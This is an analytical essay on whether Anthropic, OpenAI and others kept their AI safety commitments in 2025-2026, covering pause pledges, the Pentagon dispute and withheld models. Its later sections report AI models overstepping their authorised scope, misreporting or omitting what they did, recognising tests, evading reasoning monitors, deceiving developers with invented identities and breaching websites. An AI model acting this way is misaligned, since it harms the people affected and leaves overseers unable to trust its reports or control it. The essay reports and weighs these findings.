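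OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such minimum, and version 3.0 defines one only in terms of Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections.

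Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, resembles version 3.0 more closely. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do. Google made this kind of reservation a year before Anthropic did and drew much less criticism, probably because few people had believed that it would pause alone.

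In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promises to stop developing a model in its highest risk category. But that category covers models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique. A company's definition of danger can thus have much the same effect as a competitor clause. Anthropic's 2023 footnote was meant to prevent this.

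Each clause looks sensible for the company that wrote it, but together they create the problem that Anthropic says it fears. If one developer is careless, the clauses let all the others lower their standards. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the rival slows this process. In its new policy, Anthropic also promises to raise its standards in some cases, by making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. But it does not promise to delay a model until it has done so.

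### Commercial interest or changed beliefs

If commercial interest was one reason Anthropic rewrote its promise, then the rewrite was a case of commercial incentives overriding an ethics commitment. A week before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in an interview that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial demands (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). But the company was refusing the Pentagon's terms in the same month, so it was not giving up every promise that cost it money.

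Nobody involved has offered the innocent explanation that Anthropic had come to believe its models were less dangerous than it once feared. Karnofsky doesn't think the catastrophic risk from today's models is high, but he expects much more dangerous ones soon. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an early draft of version 3.0. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying the company was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up. The beliefs that changed were about what a pause would achieve and what such promises are good for.

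Earlier revisions give more reason for suspicion. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025, two months before it first introduced the ASL-3 protections. In mid-May, days before introducing them, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users getting around its filters.

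That may be correct, but Karnofsky also writes that protecting the weights from such employees would have been unrealistic in "the amount of time we ended up having". Under the original policy, a shortage of time was a reason to delay the model. If the goal was part of the standard, as some staff believed, Anthropic relaxed the requirement and kept to its schedule.

The direction of the revisions also fits a commercial motive. Anthropic has mostly strengthened the parts of the policy about reporting and oversight, which burden the business relatively little, and weakened the parts that could have delayed a model. However, Karnofsky's philosophy would produce the same pattern. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", so he would drop a promise that burdens the business heavily for a small benefit and keep one that burdens it little. Outsiders would find it hard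 to distinguish this approach from selective compliance unless a safeguard is both very burdensome and very valuable.

Internal documents might show whether the board discussed lost revenue when it approved version 3.0, as Meta's documents did for scam advertisements, but no such Anthropic documents are public. If Anthropic dropped the promise because its rivals would not pause, it should be willing to restore the promise once they would, so its response to a change in their behaviour would also help show why it dropped the promise.

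A company with that belief should also campaign hard for laws that bind everyone, since a law would remove the disadvantage of acting alone. Williams and Freund think Anthropic does less of this than its argument implies it should. Even strong support for regulation would not show whether the company's motive was ethical or commercial, because a company that already has expensive safeguards gains when its competitors have to pay for them too.

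The best public evidence may be Anthropic's finances. In 2023 the company promised to keep itself able to afford a pause, but the commitments it listed in 2024 no longer included this. It has since committed to buying very large amounts of computing power. If Anthropic had changed its mind only about whether a unilateral pause is useful now, it would still have good reason to stay able to pause later, since Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause might one day be right. Its spending makes that much harder, although a company that sincerely believes it must stay at the front to make AI safer would likely spend the same way.

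## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's weaker safety policy took effect, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused. The government then tried to stop federal agencies and every business that supplies the armed forces from dealing with Anthropic. Because two federal courts have since examined the dispute, much more is public about Anthropic's decision than about Google's agreement with the Pentagon.

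### Anthropic's existing military work

Anthropic had sought out military customers. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Defence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. This work began in 2024, and Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

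Military customers had looser rules than the public. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's requests or switch off a model already running on military systems, so it relied on the military to follow them.

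The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract.

### Why the word "lawful" mattered

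The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If that was true, the bans would have had little effect on the military.

The two sides disagreed about what the law already prohibits. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy Americans' personal data without a warrant and have a model analyse it. A contract allowing all lawful uses would permit this unless it also banned mass surveillance. Legal experts later found the same gap in Google's agreement.

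Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He wrote that weapons which select and attack targets without a person "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models were too unreliable to control them. He also offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable. This ban was therefore partly a judgment about reliability, and Anthropic could drop it once the models improved.

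Just before the deadline, the Pentagon proposed new wording. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the proposal came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will".

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told him that his concerns were understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised them and that he would give no company a veto. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

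Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

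The two sides kept negotiating even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

### Two laws and two courts

Accounts of the litigation can seem to contradict each other because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. One covers sensitive military information systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under it. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

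Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later conceded that the company had no access to models already in use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

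The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably see a risk because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the military cannot use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

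As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems, including when a contractor supplies it. But Lin's ruling blocks the wider federal ban and the order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*), and Morse expected the court to grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

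The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October without waiting for the courts, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than the roughly $183 million Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. But Hegseth had threatened far more than the contract. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the losses that Anthropic's executives projected in court filings in March. The table below compares them with the company's revenue, taking the third quarter of 2026 as typical of a full year.

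| Business at risk | Projected value | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The July 2025 agreement | Up to $100 million a year | 0.15% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | 0.2% |
| All expected public-sector business | More than $500 million a year | 0.7% |
| All business, including private customers | "Multiple billions" in 2026 | 3% if $2 billion, 7% if $5 billion |

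Anthropic was a good deal smaller in February, so these losses would have looked larger to the people who made the decision.

Most of the projected loss came from customers who had no dispute with Anthropic but might avoid it anyway. Paul Smith, the company's chief commercial officer, told the court that one partner had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, ending an expected $100 million in sales. Talks with financial institutions worth $180 million had run into trouble, another customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a fintech company had halved a $10 million one. These lost or threatened sales total about $300 million. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The analyst Dan Ives called it a "nightmare situation" for the company in Fortune (2026).

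Anthropic had reason to emphasise the danger, because a court will normally suspend a government action only if the harm would be hard to repair. Its projections also assumed the measures would stay in force, but Lin suspended most of them within a month. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions in business, but in its March filings the company had only predicted such losses. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that no agency had yet terminated its contracts. Lin replied that her injunction explained this. The worst did not happen, since Anthropic raised a record sum when it went public in November.

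Anthropic's expected losses are better evidence of its motives than its actual losses. If, for example, its leaders thought there was a one in four chance that Hegseth would carry out his threat, and that this would cost the company $2 billion, the expected loss would be $500 million, two and a half times the most the contract could have paid. They may also have expected to win in court, which would lower the figure, but they could not have been sure of winning.

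### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic also benefited from the dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend, while some ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions to protest against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians and several civil liberties organisations supported Anthropic in court.

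New subscribers attracted by the publicity could have replaced the Pentagon's money fairly easily. At $20 a month, 625,000 extra subscribers would bring in $150 million a year. Replacing $2 billion would take more than eight million, so publicity was unlikely to make up for the losses if Hegseth carried out his whole threat.

The effect on recruitment is harder to estimate. Many AI researchers could work at any of the leading companies, and some chose Anthropic because of its stated values. Accepting the Pentagon's terms might have driven them away, while refusing may have attracted others. Losing a few of its best people could have hurt Anthropic more than losing $150 million in sales, so even a company that cared only about profit would take recruitment into account.

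### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". The Intercept then reported that OpenAI had removed those words, although the company still prohibited customers from developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI explained that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. If it made the change to win government customers, it put commercial interests ahead of its earlier commitment by rewriting the policy. Google rewrote its own promise on weapons about a year later.

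OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon allowed all lawful uses. The part that OpenAI published barred its models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's ban because the Pentagon can change its own policy. Sam Altman said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which sounds like what the Pentagon had just refused to give Anthropic.

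Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. He was criticising a competitor, but many users and some OpenAI employees had similar doubts. In early March OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys. Altman admitted the company had rushed the deal.

On paper, at least, the amendment addressed the gap in the law that Amodei had described. If the Pentagon could accept that limit from OpenAI, it is harder to believe that Anthropic's version would have endangered military operations. But OpenAI obtained the stronger wording only after a public backlash that Anthropic's refusal had helped to cause.

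OpenAI also gained business. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that users of Maven, now the military's main system for analysing intelligence, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. Michael has good reason to play down the loss of Claude. An official who spoke anonymously at the conference where Michael spoke said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, though partly because those systems lacked features such as AI agents.

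### Claude in combat

Anthropic refused too little to satisfy people who oppose any use of AI in war. Its two bans still let the military use Claude to analyse intelligence and plan operations, including lethal ones, as long as a person made the decision to attack.

The military seems to have used Claude in this way. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit linked Claude to the 3 January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military had access to Claude through Palantir. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the model's use in a sensitive operation, and that this made him doubt the company could be trusted. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

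The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces also used Claude in their strikes on Iran, which began the day after Trump's ban. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that people make the final decisions. That assurance leaves open how carefully officers check a model's suggestions when there are many of them and little time.

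Anthropic answers the charge that it wanted to run the war by saying that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". This also means that the company took no position on whether a particular attack was right. Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, so it would often have no basis for an objection.

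### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks the armed forces face too much uncertainty if the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful uses.

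As with Google's agreement, the democratic case for this view is that voters choose the government but not a company's executives. The practical case is that a commander facing an incoming attack would not have time to call Anthropic for an exception to one of the bans. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to make such calls in real time. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules.

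A supplier that states its terms in advance doesn't have a veto if the customer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. The government's argument would be stronger if every leading developer refused the same use, or if only one had a suitable model. In February 2026, Anthropic came close to being the only one that did. Michael later said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely "solely" on one model, and it took the Pentagon about seven months to replace Claude. During that period, Anthropic's refusal could have limited what the military did.

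This is a good reason for the Pentagon to use several suppliers, as it now does. It might also justify dropping a supplier whose terms the Pentagon dislikes, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do. It doesn't justify telling unrelated businesses to shun that supplier.

### Principle or brand

The two courts disagreed about why the government excluded Anthropic, and the reason affects how much the commitment itself harmed the company. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the government excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term. If so, Anthropic would have suffered the same harm had it kept its bans quietly. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In that case, the company might have lost only the contract if it had stayed silent, and Amodei's public statement led to both the punishment and the new customers.

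Restraint seems to explain Anthropic's refusal better than brand protection does. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so giving in would probably have hurt it more than it hurt Google or xAI, which may have made refusing easier. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its competitors were accepting the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth had told its chief executive exactly what he would do. A company concerned only with revenue would more likely have signed and published some reassuring language. The evidence for restraint is stronger here than in Microsoft's refusal to sell face recognition or Google's withdrawal from the drone contest.

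The refusal is weaker evidence about Anthropic's other commitments. The company had already given up most of its restrictions on military use during the talks, and it kept two that the Pentagon said would rarely matter. These bans cost almost nothing in ordinary business and became expensive only because the government chose to punish the company for them. A promise to delay a powerful model, however, loses the company sales and time whenever it applies. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week that it defied Hegseth.

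## Models held back from release by Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each finished a powerful model and then declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because the model was unusually good at hacking, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model behaved deceptively in tests. Withholding a finished model tests a company more than promising to withhold a future one, because the finished model could already be earning money.

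### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. This was meant to let defenders repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model. The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic had adopted in February didn't obviously require this restriction, because its main thresholds concern weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause two months before it held the model back.

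A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it by turning it into a working attack. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on both abilities in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

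Epoch AI's result supports the restriction but also suggests that the benefit would not last long, because other developers would have similar models about seven months later if progress stayed on trend. Anthropic waited only about two months before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. For the rest of the seven months, the public's protection depended on how well those safeguards recognised dangerous requests.

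The restriction has since become part of how Anthropic sells its models. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable and Mythos, both released in November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This seems a sensible way to help defenders without helping attackers. It also costs Anthropic much less than keeping the model off the market.

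### OpenAI's pauses in August

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI later rated Critical for cybersecurity, was the first model whose release the company slowed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed a model's release because of hacking risks. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

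OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra and said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 18 August, the company announced new safety practices and said it was pausing some model work. Altman told TIME that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* contrasted this remark with the commercial risk of slowing down when competitors measure their lead in weeks.

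OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after news of the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

The delay did produce some safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of models under development, encryption of saved copies, and monitoring of everything the models do internally, including their written reasoning. Before staff can use a new model, it must also pass an alignment evaluation, which tests how reliably it does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also switched off an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in. It isn't clear whether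 the company ever meant to sell that model.

Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by arguing that rivals would continue if one company stopped. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic was insisting that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a reason to avoid falling behind. This seems to fit Anthropic's prediction, except that Anthropic was the rival that continued. But within a month, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

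### The statements of 12 September

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of four AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

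The four had not settled what "slow" meant or what powers the outside evaluators they discussed would have, and those details would determine whether any company had kept its word. Amodei also limited his own proposal, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led those of authoritarian states, chiefly China, because otherwise the Chinese projects would pull ahead. A company that thinks this lead is short can therefore endorse a slowdown and still pause very little.

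In an interview released the same day as his statement, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale means waiting for a large amount of money, so the decision could be a costly signal (an action that is evidence of a motive because a company without that motive would find it too expensive). However, OpenAI had other reasons to wait. eWeek notes that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, its chief operating officer and Altman's de facto deputy had all left in recent months, and few companies would choose to approach investors at such a time.

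Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the only way for the industry to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking for an extended session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. AI companies also made a commitment to the White House that month. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies.

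### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Sixteen days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

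Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor both in tests of whether it stayed within the scope people had authorised and in tests of whether it reported its actions honestly. The two faults are more dangerous together, because people can undo the damage when an agent admits it overstepped, but may not know about the damage if the agent hides what it did.

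Jain described a trade-off behind the first fault. OpenAI wants an agent to stay within its task but also to avoid "laziness" and keep going when it meets an obstacle. For example, an employee might ask an agent to update a sales report, and the agent might find that it doesn't have permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent would stop, while a useful one would look for the same figures in a place it may use or ask for permission. An agent trained too strongly to finish its tasks might use another employee's password. The persistence that benefits OpenAI comes from the same tendency that produced the failure, so commercial pressure can affect a model during training, long before anyone reviews the finished version.

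OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, the day before DevDay, its event for software developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the decision followed other recent pauses in OpenAI's model development over similar concerns. The Guardian had reported the latest of these, a halt in training, the day before.

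It isn't publicly clear who at OpenAI made the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders and experts, reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision or halt a release itself, and the board can reverse the decision.

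The Safety Advisory Group can't stop a launch alone, because Altman can overrule it. Only the committee and the board can overrule him. A public account of who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would show whether the process worked without enforcement. It did if Altman accepted his advisers' recommendation, but if the committee had to intervene, management may have wanted to launch.

The framework also mainly measures how dangerous a model's abilities are in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed on its behaviour. The closest public commitment may be OpenAI's promise, made after it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. If so, OpenAI kept its promise even though it had good commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

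### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Since the cancelled model was due in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, but it was a substantial one. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), the new model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

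After the cancellation, OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and work on the faults that had stopped the release. A base model comes from the first and most expensive stage of training, so OpenAI could keep most of what it had paid for and repeat only the later stages, which shape how a model behaves.

The new model's alignment results were better than those that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is hard to tell by how much. The main findings in OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than the cancelled model. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those in which a model works as an agent, but they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. The cancelled model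 had also been worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions. OpenAI seems to have fixed the overstepping more fully than the dishonest reporting, and to have decided that the remaining problems were acceptable.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also riskier than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. It more often showed signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting this, but argues that if models increasingly recognise tests, an unchanged score means OpenAI is losing ground, because the model may behave worse when it doesn't detect a test.

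Judging each model against the last one is also difficult when tests of the last one disagree. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute published a test in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The attacks were simulated, and the model often seemed to recognise that, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. If the institute's test is the better guide, a successor that only matches GPT-6 Astra has met a low standard.

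### What the companies did after endorsing slower development

OpenAI's record after 12 September contains both pauses and releases:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21–27 September | Released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 27 September | Had halted training of its latest models, according to press reports |
| 28 September | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 7 October | Published safety results for updated versions of Sol and Luna |
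| 26 October | Published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

OpenAI cancelled one launch and delayed its best model by some weeks, but it kept releasing new models. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) gives the dates of the September releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give the dates of the October releases.

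Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and went public the same month, whereas OpenAI had postponed its own share sale. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, the last on 18 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis titled its report on that model *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

A company can release models often and still slow down, if each one is only a little more capable than the last or if it has privately paused work on a much stronger model. Without an agreed definition of pacing, outsiders can't say that Anthropic or Google broke its commitment. Of the three companies, though, only OpenAI is publicly known to have given up a planned launch after 12 September. Sacks had asked for voluntary restraint before any law required it, and he could reasonably say he saw little of it.

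### Restraint, fear, reputation or marketing

Some people will always suspect that a company calls its model too dangerous to sell in order to advertise how powerful it is. OpenAI invited this suspicion in 2019 when it held back an early GPT model, as Kobie (2026) recalls in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The suspicion fits Mythos fairly well. By restricting it, Anthropic let every potential customer know that it had a remarkable model, and a comparable one went on general sale two months later. An honest warning can also be good publicity, so Epoch AI's finding of a real jump in ability doesn't rule out a marketing motive, but it does make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger.

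Marketing is a much weaker explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI sells Astra as an agent that works without supervision, and no business wants to hear that such an agent exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Jackson adds that investors had begun to react badly to talk of safety problems, which OpenAI would have known before it spoke.

Protecting the brand is a better explanation. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and a more deceptive successor would have undermined that claim. Customers would also have had reason to complain, because dishonest reporting and unauthorised actions make a tool less useful as well as endangering the public. A company with no interest in ethics might therefore have sent the model back for more training. Mythos was different because its skill at hacking harmed strangers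 but was useful to many potential customers.

Fear of lawsuits and new legislation probably mattered too. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. After those incidents, releasing a model that OpenAI's own tests had found more deceptive would have been reckless even on selfish grounds. If the model had then caused another breach, anyone suing the company could have used the test results as strong evidence against it, and Congress was already looking for a reason to act.

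None of this rules out sincere concern, and Jackson thinks many people who build these models believe the dangers are real. But in September, selfish and ethical reasons both supported the same decision. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a profitable launch. It is only moderate evidence of restraint, because OpenAI lost a few weeks to the delay and launching might have hurt the company more. Anthropic's restriction is similar. The company gave up about two months of general sales, but it kept its relationships with the approved organisations and avoided the blame it would have faced if criminals had used the model in a major attack.

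### Why the seller should not decide alone

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the model but finds it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one to decide. These positions are consistent because a company can make the right decision under a bad procedure, and the same procedure will apply to the next decision, when the company may be short of money or further behind its rivals. OpenAI has also given outsiders reasons not to rely on it, since it repeatedly failed to contain its models and took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had reached government medical data.

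A good decision by one company also doesn't bind the others. Anthropic could use OpenAI's delay to win customers, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have even more to gain from releasing a model quickly because they are behind. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

A company must always be free not to sell its own product, and a regulator would not need to take this freedom away. The regulator's approval would matter only when the company wanted to release a model, and would be required in addition to the company's own. Suppose a company wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and a regulator, judging independently, makes the same mistake equally often. If every release needs both approvals, only 4% of dangerous models get through. But if each also wrongly blocks 10% of safe models, 19% of safe models are released late or never. The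 second approval would therefore also delay or block some models that would have helped doctors, or defenders against hackers.

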